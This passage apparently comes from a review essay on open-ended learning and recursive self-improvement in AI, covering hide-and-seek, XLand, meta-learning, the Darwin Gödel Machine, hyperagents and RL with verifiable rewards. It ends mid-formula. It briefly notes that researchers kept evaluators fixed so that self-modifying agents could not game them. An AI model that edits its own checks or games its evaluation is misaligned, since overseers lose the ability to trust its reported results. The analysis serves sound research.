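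Then the sequence stopped. Baker and colleagues describe the space of strategies as "inherently bounded" and think it unlikely that this world will produce a seventh. One rule helps to explain why. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have no tools left. (Small teams of hiders often ran out of time to do this, so the seekers still won games, but not by inventing anything.)

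The number of stages also depended on details the designers chose. With less variation in the starting layouts, fewer strategies emerged. Changing the minimum number of long boxes, or who could unlock what, sometimes made learning far slower. Training worked when each update used a batch of 32,000 short stretches of play, but with 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps away.

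Competition did have an advantage over rewarding novelty directly. The researchers trained other agents to seek out situations they had rarely visited. These agents moved boxes a great deal when the researchers defined a situation by the boxes' positions alone, but much less when they included everything in the scene. As with novelty search in the maze, somebody had to specify which differences mattered, which was not necessary for the hide-and-seek agents.

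The agents' skills did not transfer well to new tasks. Baker and colleagues gave them five tests with the same kinds of objects and compared them with agents trained to seek novelty and agents trained from scratch. Practice at hide-and-seek helped slightly on three tests, which involved remembering places and putting boxes on targets. It gave no advantage at counting hidden boxes or, surprisingly, at building a shelter, which the hiders had done over hundreds of millions of games. An autocurriculum can apparently produce many skills without producing a more general learner.

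### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried to train generally capable agents by varying the game as well as the opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional world in which up to three players pursue goals that a program generates. Each goal combines simple relations from a set of about 200. A goal might be "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid while the opponent cannot see you". Stooke and colleagues estimated that XLand allows more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games, and more than $10^{16}$ layouts for even a small world.

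Most tasks drawn at random from such a space are useless to a given agent. The system therefore tried each candidate task ten times and kept it only if the agent seldom did very well but usually did better than a player making random moves, and if that random player did badly. The thresholds for these conditions changed during training, along with the agents. In one comparison, removing this filter lowered scores on the tasks the agent found hardest by about 65%.

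Training ran for five generations. Each generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one and also played against earlier champions. The final agent scored at least once in every automatically generated test task that a person could solve, although it had trained on none of them. Scoring once is an easy standard to meet, but the agent also coped with hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which were not in its training. In one world without a ramp to the upper floor, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

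Its failures on tasks that people wrote by hand are more informative:

- **Chasms.** The agent had to build a bridge to an object on the far side of a gap. It fell in and stayed there. No training world had contained a pit without an exit.
- **Several ramps.** It could sometimes improvise one ramp, but not the series needed to climb several floors.
- **Leading another player.** It had to bring a player who was following it to a particular spot. It did not experiment to find out what the other player was trying to do.

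After about 30 minutes of extra training on an easier version of the last task, the agent learned to do it. Across a range of hand-written tasks, such training raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, while an agent trained from scratch reached 9% in the same time. So agents trained in XLand learned skills that transferred better than those learned in hide-and-seek, at least to other tasks in the same world.

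This may no longer have been an autocurriculum in Leibo and colleagues' sense, because although the other players made the tasks harder, a generator with a fixed vocabulary produced them. Stooke and colleagues call the process potentially open-ended, limited only by what the environment can express and what the network can represent, but both limits are part of the frame. Their results also cannot show that progress would have continued, because the agents already scored in 91% of the test tasks after two generations and in 95% after five, when only impossible tasks remained.

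*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand so that the rules of the world could vary too. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch, and this rule might be hidden from the agent. The agent, AdA, got several attempts at each task and could remember earlier ones. It learned to experiment in the first few and use the results in the rest. On new tasks it improved within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without any change to its network's parameters.

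The extended world allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. AdA's 25 billion tasks came from a pool that the team drew before training, and were fewer than one in $10^{29}$ of those possible. With a bigger pool, AdA's novelty might have levelled off later. It is harder to say whether a bigger pool would have helped for long, because every task in the pool used the same few shapes, colours and relations, and the network had a fixed size.

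Later systems use neural networks to generate the worlds themselves. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a three-dimensional scene that a player can move through for a few minutes. Three months later it presented SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games using the ordinary controls. A language model sets tasks for SIMA 2 and scores its attempts, and the agent then trains on its own experience. Google DeepMind reported that this training method worked in games the agent had not seen and in worlds made by Genie.

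This widens the frame by replacing XLand's list of shapes and relations with trained models. The variety of worlds now depends on what Genie learned from its data, and the language model judges what counts as success. The company's demonstrations covered too short a period to show whether new challenges would keep coming. SIMA 2 also mostly acts alone, so it tests generated worlds rather than the idea that agents can be each other's curriculum. TerraLingua's simulated society is closer to that idea.

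### Changing who communicates with whom

In all these experiments the designers also decided which agents existed and what they could observe of one another. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, define the topology of a system at time $t$ as a directed graph

$$G^{(t)} = (V^{(t)}, E^{(t)}),$$

where $V^{(t)}$ is the set of active agents and $E^{(t)}$ is the set of links between them. A link from agent $j$ to agent $i$ means that $i$ sees what $j$ produces. The graph may change from one step to the next. An update function, $\phi$, works out each new graph from the previous one and from the internal states and inputs of the agents that were active in it.

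In a flight-booking service, for example, one agent might take the customer's request, another search for flights and a third handle the payment. An agent that offers promotions could join only once there is a booking. This changes the topology, but in a way the designers wrote into $\phi$, so a system whose links change during a run has not necessarily gone beyond its frame.

A system of $n$ agents has $2^{n(n-1)}$ possible topologies, because each of the $n(n-1)$ possible links from one agent to another can be present or absent. That makes 4,096 topologies for four agents and about $7 \times 10^{16}$ for eight. People who design such systems by hand try only a few of them.

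The choice of network can matter a good deal, but no network is best for every task. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, compared 18 kinds of network on 30 mathematical tasks. Their agents were simple optimisation programs, and a link let one agent interpret another's actions. Averaged over all tasks, the features of the network changed performance by only about 0.07 standard deviations. But denser networks did 1.60 standard deviations better on tasks that required coordination, and 0.55 worse on tasks with conflicting aims.

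The best network also depended on how widely each agent could search at each step. When eight agents could each search 10% of the range of their variables, agents with no links scored 0.956 on average, and fully connected ones scored 0.896. Each link gave an agent more variables to deal with, which made a wide search harder. When they could search only 0.1% of the range, the fully connected agents scored 0.674 and the unlinked ones 0.628, because information from the others helped each connected agent choose the right direction for a small step.

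If language-model agents behave similarly, which this experiment did not test, a topology that designers fix for good will hold a system back on some of its tasks. That is a reason to let the system look for its own. In 2024, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune proposed *automated design of agentic systems*, or ADAS. Their method works in a loop:

1. A language model, the meta agent, reads an archive of earlier agent designs and their scores. The archive starts with designs made by people.
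2. It writes the code for a new agent. The code determines how many times the agent calls a language model, what role each call plays and which calls see the answers of others.
3. The system runs the new agent on a set of test questions and adds the design and its score to the archive.

Because the designs are programs, the search space includes any topology that code can describe. Hu, Lu and Clune reported that the best designs beat hand-made ones in subjects including reading comprehension and mathematics, and still beat them on other tasks and with other language models. GPTSwarm, another method from 2024, searches over the links directly. It gives each possible link a probability, samples graphs, and makes the links in high-scoring graphs more likely.

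Searched designs can beat hand-made ones, and their advantage sometimes carries over to other tests. The comparison is fairest when both kinds of design can call the language model equally often, because an agent that asks the same question ten times and takes a vote will often do better even with a simple topology. Meluso and colleagues' results suggest caution about transfer between very different tasks, since a network that helps with one can hurt with another.

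These searches leave much of the frame fixed. In ADAS, the underlying language model, the meta agent's instructions and the test questions stay the same, and GPTSwarm also takes the kinds of agent as given. Rearranging the same models can make better use of what they know, but the gains reach a limit once the remaining errors come from the models themselves. In both methods, a stronger design scores higher on the same questions without giving the agents new problems to solve, whereas stronger seekers forced the hiders to invent new strategies. An experiment that combined the two approaches, letting competing teams redesign their own communication in a world they could permanently alter, would test the autocurriculum idea better than any of the systems below.

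| System | What varied | What stayed fixed | Whether novelty continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Style of play, and so the opponent | Rules, scoring, network structure, learning rule | Openings still changed during training; perfect play is the limit |
| Tierra | Programs and their neighbours | Instruction set, memory, competition to copy | No, it eventually loops or stalls |
| Avida | Programs, including parasites and predators | Instruction set, rewarded operations, rules of interaction | Limited by the list of operations |
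| Hide-and-seek | Both teams' strategies, starting layouts | Physics, kinds of object, locking rule, reward | Six strategies, then none expected |
| XLand | Games, layouts, other players, task filter | Physics, building blocks, about 200 relations | Progress over five generations, then the test was nearly exhausted |
| AdA | Games, layouts and some rules of the world | Task pool, building blocks, network size | Levelled off after about a month |
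| SIMA 2 in generated worlds | Worlds and tasks | World generator, task-setter and judge, controls | Not measured over a long period |
| ADAS | Agents' code, including their links | Language model, meta agent, test questions | Better designs in short searches; no long-run measurement |
| GPTSwarm | Links between agents | Language model, kinds of agent, scoring | Not measured |

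## Whether systems can improve the way they learn

ADAS can find better agent designs, but the meta agent that proposes them works the same way throughout a search. AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek teams also kept the learning rules their designers had chosen. Researchers have tried to let systems change this part of the frame, either by training the learning rule itself, much as they would any other neural network, or by letting a program rewrite its own code. Both methods have produced better learners, but it is less clear whether those learners make the next improvement more easily, which recursive self-improvement requires.

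### Two nested loops

In meta-learning, an inner loop learns a task and an outer loop adjusts how the inner loop learns. Let $\theta$ stand for the agent's parameters and $\eta$ for the adjustable settings of its learning rule. At step $k$, the rule turns the agent's latest experience, $x_k$, into a change in its parameters:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + U_\eta(\theta_k, x_k).$$

After $K$ steps, the outer loop measures how well the trained agent performs and adjusts the rule:

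$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\, \nabla_\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p}\left[J_e(\theta_K)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the collection of training tasks, $J_e(\theta_K)$ is the reward the trained agent earns on task $e$, and $\beta$ is the size of each adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_\eta$ gives the direction in which a small change to the rule would have produced better agents.

A toy example shows that the outer loop can tune a learner to its training tasks and still leave it unable to handle a different one. The learner starts at $x = 1$ and takes one step of gradient descent, $x \leftarrow x - \eta c x$, to get as close as possible to the bottom of a bowl at $x = 0$. The bowl's height is $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$. The ideal step size $\eta$ is 1 for a shallow bowl with $c = 1$ and 1/3 for a steeper one with $c = 3$. If the outer loop trains on both bowls equally, the step size that minimises their total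 height after the step is $\eta = 5/14$, or about 0.36. On an untrained bowl with $c = 10$, this step size sends the learner to about −2.6, further from the bottom than it began.

The outer loop in this example will never produce a rule that remembers earlier steps, because its designers gave it only one number to adjust. Replacing that number with a neural network would allow a far wider range of rules, but the outer loop would still use the same gradient method, tasks and reward.

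MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017, is an influential early example. It keeps ordinary gradient descent as the inner rule and learns only the agent's starting parameters. For task $i$ with error $L_i$, the inner loop computes $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$, and the outer loop adjusts the shared starting parameters $\theta$ to reduce $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$. RL-squared, from 2016, instead trains a network with a memory. After training, the network learns a new task by updating its memory while its parameters stay the same. AdA adapts to new games in much the same way.

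The ambition to build systems that improve how they learn is older than either method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1980s, when Schmidhuber proposed evolving learning procedures as well as solutions. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could alter and test. However, its success depended heavily on a human user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules.

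### A learning rule that nobody wrote

A reinforcement-learning rule normally specifies what an agent should predict, such as the total reward it can expect from a position, and how it should learn from those predictions. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used an outer loop to find both. They trained the rule only in toy environments, yet agents that used it also made some progress on Atari video games.

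In *disco rl*, the project page for an article in *Nature*, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger search by Google DeepMind. The search adjusts a neural network called the meta-network, which serves as $U_\eta$. The network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the search can determine how they are used.

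The meta-network starts out random, so the agents learn nothing useful from it. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own environment. The outer loop then estimates how well the agents perform and changes the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

One version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games and tested on ProcGen, a set of games with automatically varied levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in a three-dimensional world. Both sets were then added to the training tasks to make Disco103. Neither version was trained on the dungeon game NetHack, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or Crafter.

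Oh and colleagues say that the discovered rules beat or rival the best existing ones on several benchmarks and work well in unseen environments with very different observations and actions. The rules improved as the training tasks grew in number and variety. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) says the published results match or surpass those of human-designed rules on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter. Of these, only Crafter was new to Disco103.

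The outer loop also found predictions that nobody had specified. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how uncertain the agent's policy would soon be. A fixed outer loop can therefore discover new ideas about how to learn. But the process was not recursive. A conventional gradient method trained Disco103, which is a rule for training agents to play games, so improving the rule did not improve the search for the next one.

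The advantage over older rules also depends on the conditions. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested Disco103 on much smaller agents, which read the Atari games' memory instead of the screen. He compared it with DQN, a human-designed method from 2015, on six tasks. He also trained a rule of his own, GREMLIN, on games that random neural networks generated. The table gives average scores for five agents after four million steps, and higher is better:

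| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of the six tasks, so the rule is not better everywhere. This doesn't refute the published results, because the tasks are a hard test for a rule discovered with larger agents that learned from images.

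GREMLIN trains a learning rule on randomly generated games, so it bears on whether people have to keep supplying the tasks. In each game, one random network determines how 32 numbers change when the agent takes one of four actions, and other random networks determine the reward. The number of such games is in principle unlimited, though Gaspard used only sixteen. His rule beat the untrained one on all six human-designed tasks but never beat DQN. He ran the search once, with about 225 million steps, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best reported rule. So generated games can improve a learning rule, but nobody knows yet whether more games and training would keep improving it.

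### The regress of meta-levels

Designers could add a third loop to learn how the outer loop should work, but then they would have to fix the design of the third loop in advance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that each added loop only moves the problem up a level, leading to an infinite regress. Jaeger's argument about search spaces has the same form.

A program can avoid the regress if the code that makes changes is part of the code it can change. This is possible because a program's instructions are stored in files that the program can edit. The program can then improve its editing procedure without a further level, but something still has to determine which edits to keep.

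In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, that something is a proof. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the machine rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that doing so will increase its expected utility. While one part of the machine acts, another searches for proofs about the machine's own code and surroundings. It replaces its program $p$ with a new program $p'$ only if it proves that

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } p' \text{ now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } p \text{ and continue searching}],$$

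where $U$ is the total utility from then on. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a small gain does not justify a switch that would prevent a larger one. The proof searcher is also part of the code, and the machine can replace it on the same condition.

A Gödel machine changes its code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and such proofs are hard to find. For example, a coding agent might do better if it retried failed edits, but that depends on how a language model responds to thousands of different prompts, and nobody has axioms from which to derive those responses. A Gödel machine therefore couldn't make the change, even if a day of testing made the benefit obvious.

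### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model and some tools to edit software. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
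2. A language model reads the parent's code, the record of its attempt at a task and the test results. It proposes one general improvement to the agent. People wrote the prompt for this step, and the system cannot change it.
3. The parent edits its own code to carry out the proposal, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs.

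The best agents raised the share of tasks solved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of reported problems in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The agents had gained better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a procedure for reviewing their own proposals. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did significantly worse.

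This loop can be recursive because the same agent solves the tasks and edits the code. If it becomes a better programmer, it should also become better at reprogramming itself. But Zhang and colleagues note that this works only when the task resembles self-modification. Learning to write better poetry would not teach an agent to edit its own code. The hand-written prompt in step 2 also limits which improvements the system considers.

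### Hyperagents

Hyperagents are an attempt to remove both limits. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program. The meta agent can edit any of the code, including its own.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the first hyperagent simple. Its task agent called a language model once and returned the answer. Its meta agent had a command line, a file editor and access to earlier results, and its only instruction was to modify any part of the code.

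As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, new versions enter an archive and can become parents. Agent $i$ has a selection weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores and $n_i$ is its number of working children. For example, if $\alpha_{\text{mid}} = 0.5$, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one.

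The researchers ran each method five times and reported medians. In coding, the system with an editable meta agent raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267 after 80 iterations. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 0.142 to 0.307. The gains are similar, so in coding the editable meta agent did about as well as a method that people had tailored to the task.

The other experiments went beyond coding, and each run combined two kinds of task. In *paper review*, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In *robot reward design*, it wrote a reward function, which the researchers then used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the run, the reward had to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, it had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

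After 100 iterations, the median scores on unseen test tasks were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent kept fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
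| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The robot task best illustrates what the hyperagents achieved. A simple reward for height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The robot can get higher by jumping, but it must crouch first, which this reward discourages. The hyperagents' reward functions nearly always led to jumping, while those of the hand-customised system often left the robot standing.

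### How much the editable meta agent contributed

The version with a fixed meta agent, which works like ADAS, did significantly worse on both tasks, as did the version without an archive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement requires both a modifiable meta agent and an archive.

However, the paper review scores exaggerate the difference. The first agent scored 0.0 because the evaluation program could not parse its answers. Answering "accept" every time would have scored about 0.5, so the weaker methods' median of 0.0 almost certainly means that most of their runs still gave answers in the wrong format after 100 iterations. The comparison shows that an editable meta agent fixed this formatting problem much more reliably, but not how much better it was at judging papers.

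The comparison with the existing reviewer, which scored 0.630, is more informative because that program already worked. Even so, the language model's training data may have included some of the conferences' decisions.

The hyperagents' lead over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task, but with so few runs this is weak evidence either way. Zhang and colleagues used a test that compares results in pairs. With five pairs, such a test can reach the usual 5% threshold only if it is one-sided and the same method wins all five. The experiment supports the claim that hyperagents can do without hand-customisation, but not the claim that they outperform the hand-customised system.

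Most of the meta agent's changes to itself were good working habits, such as recording scores across versions and keeping notes on what had worked. According to one note, version 55 was accurate but too harsh, and version 64 was better balanced. When version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the meta agent traced this to an overcorrection and wrote stricter criteria. In another case, it detected that 99% of predictions were "accept", and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after it corrected this.

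Nobody told the meta agent to keep these records, so they count as unforeseen changes to how it works. But any competent engineer keeps such records, and the language model's training data would have included many descriptions of the practice. The discovered predictions in Disco103 are probably more original, even though Disco103's outer loop could not change itself.

### Transfer to mathematics grading

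Better task scores do not prove that the meta agent has improved, since a good task agent could have come from luck or a longer search. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured improvement at improving separately. Their measure, *imp@k*, keeps a meta agent fixed and lets it produce up to $k$ new task agents from a starting agent $A$ and its descendants:

$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^*) - S(A).$$

$S$ is the score on test tasks, and $A^*$ is the new agent that did best on a separate set of validation tasks. Because the meta agent can't change during this test, the result reflects what it could already do.

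They used $k = 50$ and a new kind of task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent had to choose one of four grades, and its score was the share that matched the experts' grades. The meta agents came from the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards. Since a hyperagent has two parts, the researchers also transferred each part alone:

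| Transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The transferred meta agent produced nearly all of the benefit in every run. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task. These results are good evidence that hyperagents learned something about improving agents that was useful beyond the tasks they learned it on.

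It is harder to say how much they learned, because the starting agent again scored 0.0 for giving answers in the wrong format. Part of the 0.620 gain must come from fixing the format. A meta agent that reliably notices and repairs such a fault is a better improver, but this skill matters less once the program works.

Longer runs also suggest that transfer gives a head start rather than continuing acceleration. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent keep changing for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred meta agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations without changing.

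In a further experiment, the researchers gave a transferred meta agent a human-made grading program that already worked well. After 200 iterations, the program's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 0.561 to 0.601, a much smaller improvement than the gain from 0.0 suggests. The new version was better at recognising partly correct solutions, which the original had often graded as entirely right or wrong.

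### What the hyperagents could not change

The language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of iterations all stayed fixed. The rule for selecting parents was also fixed in the main runs. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change these parts, partly for safety and partly to prevent the agents from gaming the evaluation. They say that every implemented system has some parts it cannot change, at least its hardware and its objective, and that hyperagents expand what a system can change.

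They also let the system rewrite its rule for selecting parents. It began by choosing parents at random, and in all five runs it soon adopted a known method that gives a selection bonus to agents with few children. The average score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 when the system could change the rule and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. None of these differences was statistically significant. So a part of the frame that the system can edit may improve without becoming better than a fixed part that people have designed well.

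Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible, and propose letting both develop alongside the agents. The fixed language model is another possible cause. The experiments do not separate these explanations, because no run changed only the tasks or only the model.

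### Whether an improved system is better at the next improvement

A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that the best current agent may not be the one most able to produce stronger descendants. Zhang and colleagues took account of this when they chose which hyperagents to transfer. They ranked agents by how much their descendants had improved on them, and gave less weight to more distant descendants. An agent that scored 0.68 and had three children with the same score would rank below one that scored 0.50 and had three children at 0.60. (This method also favours weak agents, whose children have more room to improve.)

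*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a precise criterion. A round of improvement shows *recursive gain* if the new version can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor, or a greater improvement with the same resources. If $W_t(q)$ is the least work that version $t$ needs for an improvement of size $q$, the criterion in terms of work is

$$W_{t+1}(q) < W_t(q).$$

Suppose version 1 of a system needs 100 hours to produce version 2, which is 10% better. If version 2 can produce another 10% improvement in 80 hours, that is a recursive gain. If it needs 120 hours, version 2 is still the better system, but the next improvement has become harder. *Recursive improvement*, in this sense, requires recursive gains over several generations.

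The transfer to mathematics grading comes close to showing one such gain. With the same starting task agent and the same 50 attempts, the later meta agent achieved far more than the first. But the evolved agents could call the language model more often in each attempt, so the same number of attempts could involve more work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that a 100-iteration run on paper review and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. The experiment also compares the first meta agent with only one later version, so it does not show that meta agents keep improving from one stage to the next.

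*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets out four conditions for a convincing test:

- One run must produce several improvements, since a single good rewrite could be luck.
- Every version must have the same evaluation budget.
- The gains must carry over to tasks that played no part in selecting the versions.
- The result must stand up against a strong agent that people developed.

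Hyperagents largely meet the conditions on repeated improvement and unseen tasks, but do not clearly meet the condition on budgets. They match the hand-customised baseline but do not significantly beat it.

Later systems have adopted the editable meta agent. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, use one to design optimisation methods. Their "hyper agent" edits its own instructions and those of a task agent, which then rewrites the optimiser's code. They report that, starting from a naive template, the system found methods that beat recent human-made ones on three types of problem. But better optimisers alone do not show that the hyper agent became a better designer.

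*Skill∞* aims at improvement ability more directly. As *Skill∞* (2026) explains, the meta agent follows a procedure called a meta-skill to improve its skills for particular tasks. The score of meta-skill $m$ on an optimisation problem $q$ is the gain it produces:

$$\text{gain}(m,q) = \text{after}_q(m) - \text{before}_q,$$

where $\text{before}_q$ is what the starting skill scores on the problem's tasks and $\text{after}_q(m)$ is what the skill scores once the meta agent has improved it by following $m$. The system then uses the meta-skill to improve the meta-skill itself. Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure to examine their agents afterwards, whereas *Skill∞* makes it the target of the search. This reduces the risk of selecting a strong performer that is a poor improver. It is also expensive, because scoring one meta-skill means running a whole optimisation for each problem.

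*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) provides the most direct comparison over several rounds. On one system with a fixed budget, an updated improver added 7.2 points on average, while the original added 4.9. The paper also follows both versions over five rounds. Between the second and fifth rounds, the gain per round fell from 7.2 points to 1.4 with the update and from 4.9 to 0.7 without it.

If these figures hold up, the updated improver was better, and its advantage lasted. But its gains shrank to about a fifth of their earlier size in three terms. If they kept shrinking at that average rate, all later terms together would add only about two points. Recursive self-improvement, in the sense of improving the improver, can therefore occur without performance accelerating.

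The falling gains don't prove that the improver got worse, because the remaining tasks may have been harder. A rise from 90% to 95% on a test can take more skill than a rise from 20% to 40%. Researchers could check whether the improver had changed by giving each version the same unimproved agents and the same amount of computation. If later versions improved those agents more, they would be better improvers even though progress on the original test had slowed.

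The language model seems to determine much of what self-editing can achieve. *Dalek* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment, STOP, in which a program that improves other programs received its own code as input. The program used a language model that this process never changed. Average performance rose over successive rounds when the model was GPT-4 and fell when it was a weaker one.

*Dalek* also cites a study that compared automatic redesign of an agent's code with simpler ways of using a model, such as letting it make more attempts at each problem, with the same feedback and computation for each. The redesigned agents did not consistently do better, and their gains carried over only partly to unseen tasks. Some apparent improvements in how systems learn may therefore come from using the same model more heavily. As with ADAS, the model's errors limit what new code around it can achieve, and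 going further would mean training the model.

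## Whether training against a fixed evaluator adds new abilities

Most leading language models start as base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers then train them further, and much of this training uses a fixed evaluator. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the base model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the training makes right answers more likely.

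Everyone agrees that training against a fixed evaluator makes models answer correctly more often. The dispute is over whether a trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, or only produces more reliably the solutions that the base model already found occasionally. In the second case, the base model's abilities would set a limit, and more training against the same evaluator would only bring a system closer to it.

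### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers try to separate the two possibilities by giving each model many attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.001$ per try. In 1,000 independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. If training raises $p$ to 0.5, the success rate on a single try (pass@1) improves five-hundredfold, but the base model could already solve the problem when measured over 1,000 tries (pass@1000).

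Because $p$ is unknown, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a pass@5 estimate of 0.5.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it could produce any solution. A solution "beyond the base model" therefore has to mean one the model is unlikely to produce within some practical number of attempts, and much of the argument is about which number to use.

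### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with trained versions of the same models. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. The results for programming and questions about images followed the same pattern.

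A checker that tests only the final answer can reward a lucky guess, and lucky guesses become more likely as a model gets more attempts. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one school mathematics set. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing does not explain the result on these problems.

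In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by *distillation* (learning to imitate a stronger model's solutions) solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do, whereas distillation can add new ways of reasoning.

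The usual learning rule makes this plausible. A common method called GRPO takes a group of $G$ attempts at a problem and gives attempt $i$ the reward $r_i$, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The update depends on how that reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

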